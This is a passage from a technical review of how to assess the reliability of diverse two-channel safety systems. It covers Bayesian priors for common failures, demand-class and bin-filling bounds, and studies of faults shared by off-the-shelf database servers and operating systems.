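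If the channels in the top row failed independently, with ten and five failures in 10,000 demands, the expected number of common failures would be 10 × 5 / 10,000, or 0.005, and there would be none more than 99% of the time. The absence of common failures is therefore no evidence of negative correlation, although it does count against the heavy overlap that the prior allowed for. Littlewood and colleagues say that it suggests negative correlation because they give the expected number under independence as 2.5, which is actually the number expected under the prior (10,000 demands at an average pAB of 0.00025). The mistake does not affect the figures in the table, which come from the prior and the likelihood.

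### How a perfect test can lower confidence

With the same prior, the median for pAB rises from 0.00025 to 0.00042 after a test of 10,000 demands in which neither channel fails, so the best possible test result makes the system look worse.

With no failures, the likelihood reduces to

(1 − pA − pB + pAB)ⁿ

When pA and pB are fixed, this expression grows with pAB. If the two channels never fail together, 15 demands in 10,000 cause at least one of them to fail. If every failure of B coincides with a failure of A, only 10 do, so a test without any failure is more likely. The chance of no failures in 10,000 demands is 3 × 10⁻⁷ when pAB is zero and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ when it is 0.0005, about 150 times higher. By Bayes's theorem, a test without failures therefore shifts belief towards the greater overlap.

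Channels with these pfds would hardly ever get through 10,000 demands without a failure, but Littlewood and colleagues show that the effect occurs for any number of demands. In 1,000 demands, the chance of no failure is between 22% and 37%, and seeing none still raises the expected pAB from 0.00025 to about 0.00027.

The logic is valid if the channel pfds are known exactly. In practice, somebody who watched both channels pass 10,000 demands would conclude that the channels were more reliable than their records suggested. The simplified prior fixes the channel pfds, so the test results can change only the belief about overlap.

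The likelihood also shows how many channel failures the assessor needs to see. Suppose there are no common failures. As pAB increases from zero, the logarithm of the clear-box likelihood falls at a rate of approximately

r₂/pA + r₃/pB − n

while the black-box rate is n. If both channels fail as often as expected, r₂/pA and r₃/pB each equal n, and the two rates are the same. (The clear-box advantage in the table arises because its likelihood falls more steeply at larger overlaps.) If each channel fails half as often as expected, the rate is zero, and the test says almost nothing about small overlaps. With no channel failures it is −n, which produces the paradox. Littlewood and colleagues advise using this prior only if the test is long enough to produce some channel failures.

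### A simpler prior meant to be pessimistic

Most assessors do not know the channel pfds, but they may be able to defend an upper limit for each. Littlewood and colleagues suggested treating each pfd as if it were exactly at its limit and combining this with the assessor's real prior for pAB. The assessor then needs only two limits and one distribution instead of a full joint prior. The researchers hoped this would always give a more pessimistic result than the full prior.

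To test this, they built a full prior with an upper limit of 0.01 for each channel and ran it alongside the simplified one on several imaginary records of 4,000 demands. These are the values that the assessor would be 95% sure pAB does not exceed:

| Record of 4,000 demands | Black-box | Full prior | Simplified prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| no failures of any kind | 0.0005 | 0.00473 | 0.00725 |
| 1 common failure, 24 of A, 20 of B | 0.00115 | 0.00076 | 0.00275 |
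| no common failures, 20 of A, 15 of B | 0.0005 | 0.00067 | 0.00331 |

Before the tests, the value was 0.00485. The simplified prior was more pessimistic than the full one in every case, by a factor of three to five when the channels had failed a realistic number of times. The simplified prior could still be useful to an assessor with some margin to spare.

The simplified prior is useless for a test without failures. It raises the bound from 0.00485 to 0.00725, because it treats the channel pfds as known and is therefore subject to the same paradox. This is a serious limitation because an operator hopes to bring the regulator a test without failures.

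The full prior partly has the same problem. After the failure-free test, the 95% bound falls slightly, but the median for pAB rises from 0.00225 to about 0.0035. The prior concentrates the channel pfds around 0.0067 and 0.005 without fixing them, so the assessor expects about 27 failures of A and 20 of B. Very strong beliefs about the channels are therefore enough to produce the paradox, even without certainty.

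The bottom row of the table also shows that using the channel records can make the claim worse. The clear-box bound with the full prior is 0.00067, compared with 0.0005 for the black box. Littlewood and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two rows to how strong the evidence of negative correlation is, but again their expected number of common failures is too high. They give 1.4 for the record with one common failure, but the expected number under independence is about 0.13, so that record is, if anything, evidence of positive correlation. A better explanation for the bottom row is that both channels failed less often than expected under the prior, which weakens the evidence against overlap, as described above.

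The simplified prior is also not guaranteed to be conservative. Littlewood and colleagues say that it may not be when the test results are extremely unlikely under the assessor's own prior, and they had not found general conditions under which it would be. To be sure, an assessor would have to compare it with the full prior, which removes the reason for using it. Later researchers turned to conservative Bayesian inference instead.

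### Systems with more than two parts

Plants often replace one part of an old system and keep the rest. In *Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems Upgraded with Fault-Tolerant Off-the-Shelf Software*, Popov (2012) considers a protection system in which a new two-channel component, perhaps a pair of different smart sensors, replaces one that the manufacturer no longer makes. The old part, channel A, channel B and the interface that connects them can each succeed or fail on a demand, which gives 16 possible outcomes and 15 unknown probabilities. Assuming that the interface is perfect reduces the unknowns to seven, still far more than most assessors could describe in a joint prior.

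Popov's solution, published in a journal in 2013, combines the results from two views of the system. The coarse view divides the system into the old part and the new component, ignoring the channels inside the component. The refined view covers only those two channels. Each view has three unknowns and uses the four-outcome method already described. Each produces a posterior for the new component's pfd, and the two posteriors usually differ because the refined view includes the channels' separate failures.

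The assessor then "recalibrates" the coarse view. For each possible pfd of the new component, the coarse view gives a distribution for the old part's pfd and for how often the two fail together. The assessor keeps that distribution, but takes the probabilities of the component's own pfd from the refined view:

recalibrated posterior = coarse posterior for everything else, given the component's pfd × refined posterior for the component's pfd

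In one of Popov's examples, the system fails if either the old part or the new component fails. In 4,000 demands, the old part fails four times and each of the new component's two channels fails ten times. Both channels fail together twice, and the old part fails both times too. Because a fifth of each channel's failures were common failures, confidence that the new component's pfd is below 0.003 is lower in the refined view, at about 40%, than in the coarse view, at about 70%. Yet recalibration raises confidence that the whole system's pfd is below 0.004 from 50% to almost 80%.

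According to Popov, this happens because, under the coarse view, the evidence indicates that the component fails on demands where the old part fails anyway. A higher pfd for the component then implies more overlap between the two, and more overlap means fewer demands on which the system fails. This is the reverse of overlap's usual effect, because the system here fails if either part fails. The conclusion depends on the assumption that recalibration leaves the relationship between the two parts unchanged, and the evidence for that relationship comes from two demands.

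To test whether the extra work improves predictions, Popov simulated systems whose true pfds he knew. He divided the simulated demands into batches and, before each batch, used the black-box, coarse and recalibrated models to predict how many system failures it would contain. To compare two models, he multiplied together the probabilities each had given to the observed numbers of failures and compared the products. He also used u-plots, which show whether a model's predictions are consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

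The recalibrated model did best in most of the examples. In one, where the two channels often failed separately but rarely together, the recalibrated model's product reached about 7,000 times the coarse model's. The black-box model later became more accurate than either. In another example all three models were indistinguishable, and in a third the recalibrated model was too optimistic about batches without failures. Popov concludes that an assessor should run several models and use whichever has been predicting best, rather than trust recalibration in advance.

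This advice works only if the system fails often enough to distinguish between the models. The parts of his simulated systems had pfds between about 0.001 and 0.005, except that two of the systems included an old part that never failed. Each batch contained 100 or 200 demands. Even then, most batches contained no system failure. With a system pfd of 10⁻⁴, 98% of batches of 200 demands would contain no failure, and any reasonable model would have predicted that.

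## Tighter bounds from classes of demand, 2003 to 2014

A channel with an overall pfd of 10⁻³ may be equally weak on every kind of demand, or it may handle most kinds almost perfectly and one kind badly. An assessor who knows how each channel performs on each kind can sometimes bring the bound on pAB below the pfd of the better channel, even without testing the two channels together.

### The better channel in each class

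Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, derive such bounds from demand classes. A demand class is a set of demands that the assessor treats alike, such as all fast losses of coolant. Let f(i) be the probability that a demand belongs to class i, and let pA(i) and pB(i) be the pfds of the two channels on demands of that class. Within each class, as over all demands, the channels cannot fail together more often than the better one fails alone. Adding up the classes gives

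pAB ≤ f(1) × min(pA(1), pB(1)) + f(2) × min(pA(2), pB(2)) + …

This bound never exceeds the overall pfd of the better channel. In every class the minimum is at most pA(i), so replacing each minimum with pA(i) cannot lower the sum, which then equals pA. The same argument with pB(i) shows that the bound is at most pB. The bound is strictly lower than both pA and pB if each channel is the better one in at least one class.

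Suppose fast and slow losses of coolant are equally likely, and each channel is good at one of them:

| Class | Probability | pfd of A | pfd of B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast loss | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.00199 | 0.00001 |
| Slow loss | 0.5 | 0.00199 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| All demands | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The overall figures alone would support a claim of 0.001, and the class figures support a claim 100 times stricter. This bound does not assume that A and B fail independently, so it holds even if A fails on every slow loss on which B fails.

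The bound can be lower than the product of the two overall pfds. If the smaller values in the table were 10⁻⁷ and the larger ones rose slightly to keep the averages at 0.001, the bound would be 10⁻⁷, a tenth of what independence would give. The covariance between the channels is negative in that case.

If A is better in every class, however, the bound is pA and the assessor gains nothing from the classes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Design Diversity* that the result depends on the data for the particular pair, so the assessor cannot count on a tighter bound in advance.

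The same proof, applied inside a class, shows that splitting it into smaller classes never raises the bound. The bound is the pfd of the better channel when there is only one class, and exactly pAB when every possible demand has its own class, because each pfd is then 0 or 1. How close an assessor can get to pAB depends on how detailed the channels' records are.

Littlewood and colleagues also describe a more optimistic figure, found by multiplying the two pfds within each class instead of taking the smaller one. They treat it as a lower limit on pAB because they expect failures within a class to be positively correlated. In the table above, it is 2 × 10⁻⁸, about 1/500 of the upper bound.

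The two limits are close only if the weaker channel nearly always fails in the classes that contribute most to them. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is of a kind that B was hardly designed for, so that B fails on 90% of these demands and A on 1%. This class adds 10⁻⁵ to the upper limit and 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the lower one. If the other classes add little, the assessor knows pAB quite accurately. The upper limit follows from the class figures alone, but the lower one also depends on a belief about correlation.

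### Finding a figure for every class

The method needs the probability of each class and a pfd for each channel in each class. The two channels can have separate records, which makes the method useful for systems assembled from existing products. Within each class, though, the test demands must have the same mix as the demands the plant will produce.

The average pfd can differ greatly between classes of demand. In an experiment that Eckhardt and colleagues published in 1991, 20 programs each ran on about 900,000 inputs while the experimenters simulated failures of some sensors, creating six states of the environment. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) gives the average pfd of a single program as 0.000038 in the easiest state and 0.028928 in the hardest, a factor of about 760. If all six states were equally likely, the hardest would account for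 80% of failures. A claim for a pair of these programs would then depend mostly on how the better program performed in that state.

Popov and colleagues applied their bounds to data from this experiment. Littlewood and colleagues report that, for some operational profiles, the upper bound on pAB was lower than the product of the two programs' estimated pfds. For those profiles, an assessor could therefore have claimed higher reliability from the class records without assuming independence than from the overall figures with that assumption.

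The figures for each class are uncertain. If a channel has no failures in a class, the obvious estimate of its pfd there is zero, so the class adds nothing to the sum. Littlewood and colleagues call such estimates misleading and recommend confidence bounds, which an assessor can calculate even without any failures. For example, 460 failure-free tests in a class support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the channel's pfd there is at most 0.01.

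All these bounds must hold at once. With six classes and two channels there are twelve of them, and if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 12%. To be 99% confident in all twelve, the assessor would need about 99.92% confidence in each, which takes roughly 54% more tests than 99% confidence in each would.

The method also does not reduce the new testing needed to reach a strict target. In the coolant example, bounding each class at 10⁻⁵ takes about 460,000 failure-free tests of A on fast losses and as many of B on slow ones, while the same claim takes about 460,000 failure-free tests of the complete system. The method is more useful when the channels already have long records of their own.

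### One channel without software

The probability of failure on each class of demand is easier to estimate for hardware than for software. A simple hardware channel fails mostly because components are broken, so engineers can put all demands that need the same equipment into one class. In fault tree analysis, they list the combinations of component failures that would disable the channel and add up their probabilities. But software may succeed on one demand and fail on another in the same class because a single sensor reading differs.

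*A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) started from a real reactor whose safety case distinguished fewer than 20 demand classes. The safety case gave a hardware pfd for each class, but only an overall pfd for the software. The method applies to systems where channel A contains hardware and software and channel B contains only hardware, as at Sizewell B.

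Let hA(i) and hB(i) be the hardware pfds of the two channels in class i, and s(i) the pfd of A's software. If the channels fail independently within each class, then

pAB = sum over classes of f(i) × hB(i) × [hA(i) + s(i) − both(i)]

where both(i) is the probability that A's hardware and software fail on the same demand. Nobody is likely to know this value, but setting it to zero can only make pAB larger. That leaves s(i), and the assessor knows only its average over all demands, which is the overall software pfd. The worst value of pAB comes from distributing this average among the classes in the most damaging way.

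### Filling the worst classes first

Bishop and colleagues call their procedure bin-filling, with each class as a bin:

1. Rank the classes by hB(i), with the highest first.
2. In the first class, set s(i) to 1 − hA(i), so that channel A fails on every demand. This uses up f(i) × (1 − hA(i)) of the overall software pfd.
3. Do the same in the next class, and continue until too little of the software pfd remains to fill a class.
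4. Divide what remains by that class's f(i) to obtain its s(i), and set s(i) to zero in every later class.

This gives the worst case because moving software failures to a class where B is weaker increases pAB. If the failures moved from class j to class i make up a share δ of all demands, pAB changes by δ × (hB(i) − hB(j)). An arrangement that uses a lower-ranked class while leaving room in a higher-ranked one therefore cannot be the worst. Bishop and colleagues prove the result formally as a linear programming problem.

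In their six-class example, the overall software pfd is 0.001. The last column gives each class's contribution to pAB in millionths.

| Class | f(i) | hB(i) | hA(i) | Worst-case s(i) | Total pfd of A | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 1 | 6.300 |
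| 4 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The contributions add up to 7.32 × 10⁻⁶. Ignoring the variation and using a software pfd of 0.001 in every class would give 0.680 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 10.8 times lower. The zeros for classes 5 and 6 appear because a software failure adds more to the total in the classes where B is weaker, not because anyone believes the software is perfect in those two classes.

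Without the classes, the assessor could claim only the overall pfd of the better channel, B, which is 0.000466, compared with about 0.00114 for channel A. Bin-filling lowers the claimed pfd by a factor of about 64. The improvement is so large because B handles more than 99% of demands even in its worst class, so it covers most of A's software failures whichever class they fall in.

The gap between the worst case and the naive figure depends on how much B's hardware pfd, hB(i), varies between classes of demand. In a second example from Bishop and colleagues, hB(i) varies only between 0.005 and 0.009, and the worst case is 2.88 × 10⁻⁵, 16% above the naive figure of 2.48 × 10⁻⁵. If hB(i) were the same in every class, the two figures would be equal, because it would not matter in which classes the software failed.

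The bound is fairly robust to errors in the class probabilities. In the six-class example, class 3 accounts for 86% of the bound. If class 3 were ten times rarer, the bound would fall only to about 6.5 × 10⁻⁶, because most of the software pfd would move to class 4, where B is almost as weak.

The worst case also requires the software to fail on almost every demand in classes 1 to 3, which a few tests in each class would confirm or rule out. Suppose the software passes 460 tests in each of the first five classes, which supports a limit of 0.01 on s(i) in each. With that limit, the worst case spreads the same overall pfd over all five classes, and the bound falls to 1.27 × 10⁻⁶, less than twice the naive figure. Bishop and colleagues advise using class estimates for the software where they exist, and say that these could lower the bound by orders of magnitude.

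### When the hardware figures are wrong

Within a class, the calculation multiplies the average pfds of the two channels. This is correct if the channels fail independently on each demand and at least one of them has the same pfd throughout the class. If one channel is equally likely to fail on every demand in the class, the probability that both fail doesn't depend on which demands the other mishandles.

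If B's pfd varies within a class, the bound can be far too low. In class 6, for example, B's average pfd is 0.0004. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 in this class occurs in conditions that raise B's pfd to 0.2, and that its pfd on the others is about 0.0002. B's average pfd for the class and its overall pfd are unchanged, but the software might fail on exactly those rare demands. The true worst case is then about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, some 25 times the calculated bound.

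*The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (2004), an earlier paper by the same researchers, includes a warning about this and a remedy, which is to use the largest pfd that B has on any demand in the class. With 0.2 for all of class 6, the bound becomes about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is safe again. The researchers expect the usual caution in hardware estimates to provide much of this protection already. An assessor who knows about the unusual conditions can instead give them a class of their own.

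Events that damage both channels also need their own class. An earthquake may break equipment in A and B at once, which the method can account for by assigning both channels a high pfd in that class. If class 1 were an earthquake that always disabled B, the bound in the example would rise from 7.3 to 17.2 millionths. The channels must also be isolated, so that a failure in one cannot cause a failure in the other.

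Design faults in channel B are harder to deal with because fault trees cover broken components but not mistakes in the wiring logic that make B fail whenever certain readings occur together. Suppose the designers of both channels relied on the same wrong analysis of a rare event, and both channels fail whenever that event happens. If it accounts for one demand in 10,000, pAB is at least 10⁻⁴, about 14 times the bound.

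If B's logic is too complex for the assessor to rule out such faults, Bishop and colleagues recommend a more conservative method, such as taking the better channel in each class. But without separate figures for the software in each class, the assessor must allow for the possibility that A is at least as unreliable as B in every class. In the six-class example, a software pfd of 0.00033 would be enough for this, and the software's pfd is 0.001. The claim therefore returns to 0.000466, losing the 64-fold improvement.

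### A similar bound for programs not yet written

Bishop and Strigini (2014), in *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, apply related reasoning to the average pair in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In that model, both programs fail on demand x with probability θ(x)², the square of its difficulty. If no demand has a difficulty above θmax, then θ(x)² is at most θmax × θ(x). Averaging over all demands gives

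average pAB ≤ θmax × average pfd of one program

In the toy plant with five demands, the hardest demand has a difficulty of 0.7 and the average pfd is 0.0058. The bound is their product, 0.0041, which is close to the true value of 0.0037. The formula holds for any operational profile, so a manager could use it before knowing how often each demand will occur.

A manager might instead know only the ratio k between the highest and lowest difficulty. As long as the average pfd is below 2/(k + 1), Bishop and Strigini show that

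average pAB ≤ (k + 1)² / 4k × (average pfd)²

They illustrate this with about 3,000 programs written for a simple mathematical problem. The difficulty ranged from 0.1012 to 0.2282, so k was 2.25, and an average pair would fail together at most 17% more often than if its programs were independent. But this formula is useless if there is any demand that no team would get wrong, because k is then infinite. The toy plant has one such demand, and real systems probably have many.

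Bishop and Strigini also looked for a way to estimate difficulty before development. They suggest that it might be proportional to the amount of logic needed to handle a demand. As a first check, they used survey data on 96 programs for programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers) and found that the number of faults grew roughly in proportion to program size. There were few faults, however, and they compared whole programs rather than demands. They conclude that nobody yet has a credible way to estimate difficulty for a specific safety application.

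## How much diversity off-the-shelf products have shown, 2004 to the present

Products already on the market provide evidence that is unavailable for a new project. Several firms have built the same kind of product separately, and users have reported faults in each for years. A system builder can buy two of these products for much less than it would cost to develop one, and can check how many of their known faults coincide.

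### Running one database's bugs on another

A database server stores data and answers requests written in SQL, a standard language. In *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004) collected 181 bug reports for four servers: Interbase, PostgreSQL, Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server. Each report came with a script, a series of SQL statements that should reproduce the failure. The researchers ran each script on the server it was reported for, then translated it into the SQL dialect of each other server that had the necessary features and ran it there. They counted a shared failure whenever two servers failed on the same script, even if the servers failed in different ways.

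*Fault Tolerance via Diversity for Off-The-Shelf Products* (Gashi, Popov and Strigini, 2007) updated these results and added 92 reports for later releases of the two open-source products, PostgreSQL and Firebird (the successor to Interbase).

| | Original reports | Reports for later releases |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 181 | 92 |
| Scripts that made their own server fail | 152 | 84 |
| Scripts that made two servers fail | 12 | 5 |
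| Scripts that made more than two fail | 0 | 0 |
| Scripts that made two servers fail identically, without any warning | 4 | 1 |

The last row matters because a database user needs the right answer, whereas a reactor is safe if either shutdown channel acts. Middleware, the software between the user and the two database servers, compares the servers' answers. It detects a failure if the answers differ, or if a server crashes or returns an error message, but not if both servers return the same wrong answer.

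Detecting a failure is also easier than recovering from it. If the servers give different answers and neither has reported an error, the middleware cannot determine which is right. Depending on the pair, between 34% and 61% of the bugs in the original set made one server fail visibly while the other kept working, so the pair could have continued. Most of the other bugs would have required someone to investigate, or the middleware to rephrase the request and try again.

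These are the results for each pair in the original set:

| Pair | Scripts that made at least one fail | Both failed | Identical and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbase and PostgreSQL | 49 | 1 | 1 |
| Interbase and Oracle | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Interbase and Microsoft | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| PostgreSQL and Oracle | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL and Microsoft | 48 | 7 | 1 |
| Oracle and Microsoft | 18 | 0 | 0 |

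Even in the worst pair, Interbase and Microsoft, a comparison would have revealed the failure for 41 of the 43 bugs. Two identical copies of one server would have done much worse. About 65% of the bugs in this set produced wrong results and only 17% crashed the server. But the usual database replication schemes assume that a failing server stops or reports an error.

The counts are so small that a single fault can change them a lot. Five of the seven failures shared by PostgreSQL and Microsoft's server came from scripts that PostgreSQL failed near the beginning because it could not create a certain kind of index. Microsoft's server failed later in the same scripts, probably for different reasons. PostgreSQL's developers fixed the index fault in their next minor releases, and PostgreSQL then passed all five scripts.

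The sample also leaves out part of what the products do. Of the 181 scripts, 70 would run on only one server because they used features that the others lacked. A diverse pair would have to do without those features or imitate them. Oracle contributed only 18 reports because most of its published reports had no script. It also ran 80 scripts from the other three products. The researchers could not judge whether it was unacceptably slow on seven of these, and it failed on none of the rest.

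Pairing two releases of the same product helped less than pairing different products. Of 93 bugs that made PostgreSQL 7.0 or 7.2 fail, 35 affected both releases. Of 84 bugs that made Interbase or Firebird fail, 57 affected both. When Gashi and colleagues paired either release of PostgreSQL with either Interbase or Firebird, no pair had more than two shared failures, out of 65 to 79 bugs. An old release can still protect against mistakes made in an upgrade. At least 15 of the bugs reported for PostgreSQL 7.2 were in functions that had worked correctly in 7.0.

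### Vulnerabilities shared by operating systems

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to break a system's security. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, counted how many vulnerabilities 11 server operating systems had in common between 1994 and 2011. They considered a service that runs on four servers and works correctly as long as an attacker controls at most one of them. If all four run the same operating system, an attacker can take over the whole service with one newly discovered vulnerability.

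Their data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products each vulnerability affects. After removing unclear, disputed and duplicate entries, they had 2,270 vulnerabilities. They counted a vulnerability as shared if the database listed it for at least two of the operating systems. They assumed that the same attack would work on each, but did not test this as the database researchers had.

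They counted separately for full installations and for stripped-down servers, which have no optional applications and which an attacker can reach only through the network. These are some of the 55 pairs:

| Pair | Shared, full installation | Shared, stripped-down server |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2003 and Windows 2008 | 282 | 40 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and FreeBSD | 57 | 33 |
| OpenBSD and Solaris | 13 | 6 |
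| Debian and Solaris | 4 | 2 |
| OpenBSD and Debian | 2 | 0 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 0 | 0 |

The proportion of vulnerabilities that two operating systems share varies widely from pair to pair. Debian had 213 vulnerabilities on a full installation. Red Hat, another version of Linux, shared 31% of them, and OpenBSD shared 1%. Windows 2008 had 334, of which 84% also affected Windows 2003. According to the published table, nine pairs shared no vulnerabilities on full installations and 18 shared none on stripped-down servers, although the paper's text gives 11 and 21.

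On stripped-down servers, few vulnerabilities affected more than two operating systems. The totals and pair counts together imply about 555 different vulnerabilities, of which 375 affected one operating system, 130 affected two, 43 affected three, and seven affected four or more. When two or three systems shared a vulnerability, they mostly belonged to one family, such as Windows or the BSD systems (OpenBSD, NetBSD and FreeBSD), whose members share a lot of code.

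The seven vulnerabilities that affected the most operating systems were in functions that nearly every server needs. Three were in the software for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and one was in BIND, a widely used program for looking up internet addresses. The others were in two remote login services and a basic system function. Operating systems from different families can share such faults because their makers reuse the same code or separately implement the same flawed method.

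Garcia and colleagues also tested whether past counts of shared vulnerabilities could guide the choice of operating systems. They used the data for 2000 to 2009 to choose sets of four systems with few shared vulnerabilities, then looked at 2010 and 2011. In those two years, each set had two shared vulnerabilities on full installations and none on stripped-down servers.

This test was easy to pass. In 2010 and 2011, only pairs of BSD systems or pairs of Windows versions shared any vulnerability on stripped-down servers, so any set with one system from each family would have done equally well. Some of the older counts also predicted poorly. Debian and Red Hat shared 52 vulnerabilities on full installations from 2000 to 2009, more than all but two of the 45 pairs in the test, and none in the next two years. This may be partly because the database listed only five vulnerabilities for Debian in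 those two years.

Results for individual releases look even better, but the data are more doubtful. Among seven releases of Debian and ten of Red Hat, 85% of the possible pairs had no vulnerability in common. The database sometimes fails to list an old release as vulnerable when it is, which would make releases look more different than they are.

Other data are less favourable to diversity. Garcia and colleagues cite a study by Rajnovic of 2,356 security notices published between 2000 and 2010, 21% of which affected more than one vendor. Rajnovic concluded that diversity does not automatically remove common points of failure. Garcia and colleagues reply that the notices covered all kinds of products, including many applications that matter little on a server.

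### From a count of faults to a probability

Knight and Leveson ran their programs on random tests and counted failures, whereas the database and operating-system studies counted faults. Gashi and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a count of faults would still measure reliability. In that case, every failure during one year leads to exactly one report, nobody changes how they use the database or installs a new release, and the assessor's use resembles that of the average user who sends reports.

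Suppose users of product A report mA failures in that year, and product B also fails in mAB of these cases. If the same users had run A and B together, they would have had mAB failures of the pair instead of mA failures of A. The ratio mAB/mA is an estimate of pAB/pA, the fraction of A's failures that remain after adding B.

Of the original PostgreSQL scripts, 33 could run on Microsoft's server, and two of them made it fail. In the ideal case, adding Microsoft's server would therefore remove about 94% of those PostgreSQL failures. Twenty Microsoft scripts could run on PostgreSQL, and six made it fail, which suggests that adding PostgreSQL would remove only 70% of those Microsoft failures. Both figures can be right, since pAB/pA and pAB/pB differ when one product is more reliable than the other. But five of the six PostgreSQL failures came from the index fault, so the 70% is mostly the result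 of that one fault.

In reality some faults cause far more failures than others. Suppose each of A's faults affects a separate set of demands, and let q be the probability that the next demand falls in the set for a particular fault. Then pA is the sum of q over all of A's faults, and pAB is the sum over the faults that B shares. If the count covers all of A's faults, dividing one sum by the other gives

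pAB / pA = (mAB / mA) × (average q of the shared faults / average q of all A's faults)

The studies measured only the first factor. The second factor equals 1 if shared faults are triggered as often as the average fault, but it could be much larger or smaller.

Suppose product A has 50 faults. One affects a common kind of request and causes a failure on one demand in 100,000. The other 49 each cause a failure on one demand in ten million. The pfd of A is then 1.49 × 10⁻⁵. Two possible partners are available:

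| Partner | Faults shared with A | Share of A's faults | pAB | Share of A's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | the common one | 2% | 10⁻⁵ | 33% |
| C | five of the rare ones | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 97% |

Someone who chose by counting shared faults would pick B, which shares only one with A, and get a system that would fail 20 times as often as the system with C. The 49 faults that B does not share make little difference because together they cause only a third of A's failures.

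The faults that the database servers shared probably also differed in how often they would cause failures, though each counts as one shared fault. Firebird and Microsoft's server both crashed on arithmetic expressions thousands of characters long, which Gashi and colleagues expect to be rare in practice. PostgreSQL and Firebird both rejected certain valid updates to a column whose values must be unique, which the researchers expect to happen fairly often in a database with many updates.

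A shared fault may also affect the two products on different sets of demands. Microsoft's server crashed on expressions longer than 2,834 characters, while Firebird crashed only on those longer than 8,000. An expression of 9,000 characters would make both fail, but Firebird would keep running on any expression between the two limits.

### Why the reports do not supply the missing factor

The number of bug reports for a fault doesn't reliably show how often it caused failures, because many vendors discourage users from reporting bugs that are already known. One report may represent a single failure or many thousands. Detailed failure logs would be much better evidence, but vendors rarely have them and are reluctant to share those they do have.

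Users are also more likely to report a crash, which they notice immediately, than a wrong value in a stored record, which may have no visible effect for months. Gashi and colleagues think the reports therefore understate the benefit of diversity, since a second product is most useful against wrong answers that nobody would otherwise notice. This is plausible, but identical wrong answers from both products could also go unreported for the same reason.

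For operating systems, the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how much attention researchers pay to a product. A system with few users may have few known vulnerabilities because few people have looked for them. The count of shared vulnerabilities may be too high if the database names a product that nobody has checked, and it is too low if the database omits an affected product. The database listed six systems for the most widely shared TCP vulnerability but omitted Red Hat, although Red Hat stated on its website that some of its releases were affected. The entry for the BIND vulnerability listed five systems and linked to the websites of three more.

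Even perfect reports would reflect the average user's operational profile, which may be quite different from the assessor's. For vulnerabilities there may be no stable profile, because an attacker chooses the demand.

Ordinary testing does not easily fill the gap. Gashi and colleagues ran a few million queries on the database servers, including some based on a standard benchmark, and saw no failures. If they ran three million independent queries, the failure probability would be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per query with 99% confidence, but only for that mix of queries. The benchmark uses a limited set of well-tried features, while the known bugs often involve unusual ones. Because there were no failures, the tests also gave no information about how often one server would be right when the other was wrong.

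### Choosing a pair

Large differences between counts can still help a buyer choose. The two releases of PostgreSQL shared 35 of 93 bugs (38%), while PostgreSQL 7.2 and Firebird shared two of 65 (3%). The two releases would be the better pair in this respect only if the faults shared by PostgreSQL and Firebird occurred in use about 12 times as often, relative to the average fault, as those shared by the two releases. This is possible, as the example with partners B and C shows, but a buyer who knows nothing about the frequencies has good reason to prefer two different products. The same reasoning favors choosing operating systems from different families.

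Small differences in the proportion of shared bugs do not show that one pair of products is more diverse than another. Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server shared none of 18 bugs, and Interbase and PostgreSQL shared one of 49. Even if the 18 were a random sample of all the bugs in the two products, the true proportion of shared bugs could be as high as 15% at the 95% confidence level.

A diverse pair also has drawbacks. The middleware may contain faults of its own, which the second server does not protect against, and making the servers process updates in the same order slows them down. Gashi and colleagues recommend a diverse pair as a reasonable precaution for users who would suffer badly from failures, mostly need standard SQL features and do not make very frequent updates.

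To estimate a pfd, an assessor would also need to estimate the probability that the plant or business will produce a demand that triggers each known shared fault. Adding up these probabilities would give only a lower limit on pAB, because the products may also share faults that nobody has found, and a conservative claim needs an upper limit. Repairing the known faults would remove even the lower limit and leave the unknown ones, about which the reports give only indirect evidence. Shared failures stayed rare in the later database releases, at 5 of 84 reproduced bugs compared with 12 of 152 in the original set, which is somewhat reassuring.

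Once a pair of servers is running, its owner can collect better evidence than any list of bugs. The owner can have the middleware record every request on which the servers disagree, then find out which server was wrong. This would show how often each server fails on the owner's own requests while the other succeeds. The record would not include requests on which both servers gave the same wrong answer.

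## Putting a number on doubt about independence, 2011 to 2013

An assessor can use fault counts and development records to form an opinion about how likely two channels are to fail together. The assessor may be able to say only that the channels are probably no worse than independent. Between 2011 and 2013, researchers at the Centre for Software Reliability worked out what reliability claim a single such opinion can support, first for one system and then for a pair of channels.

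### One stated belief and the worst case behind it

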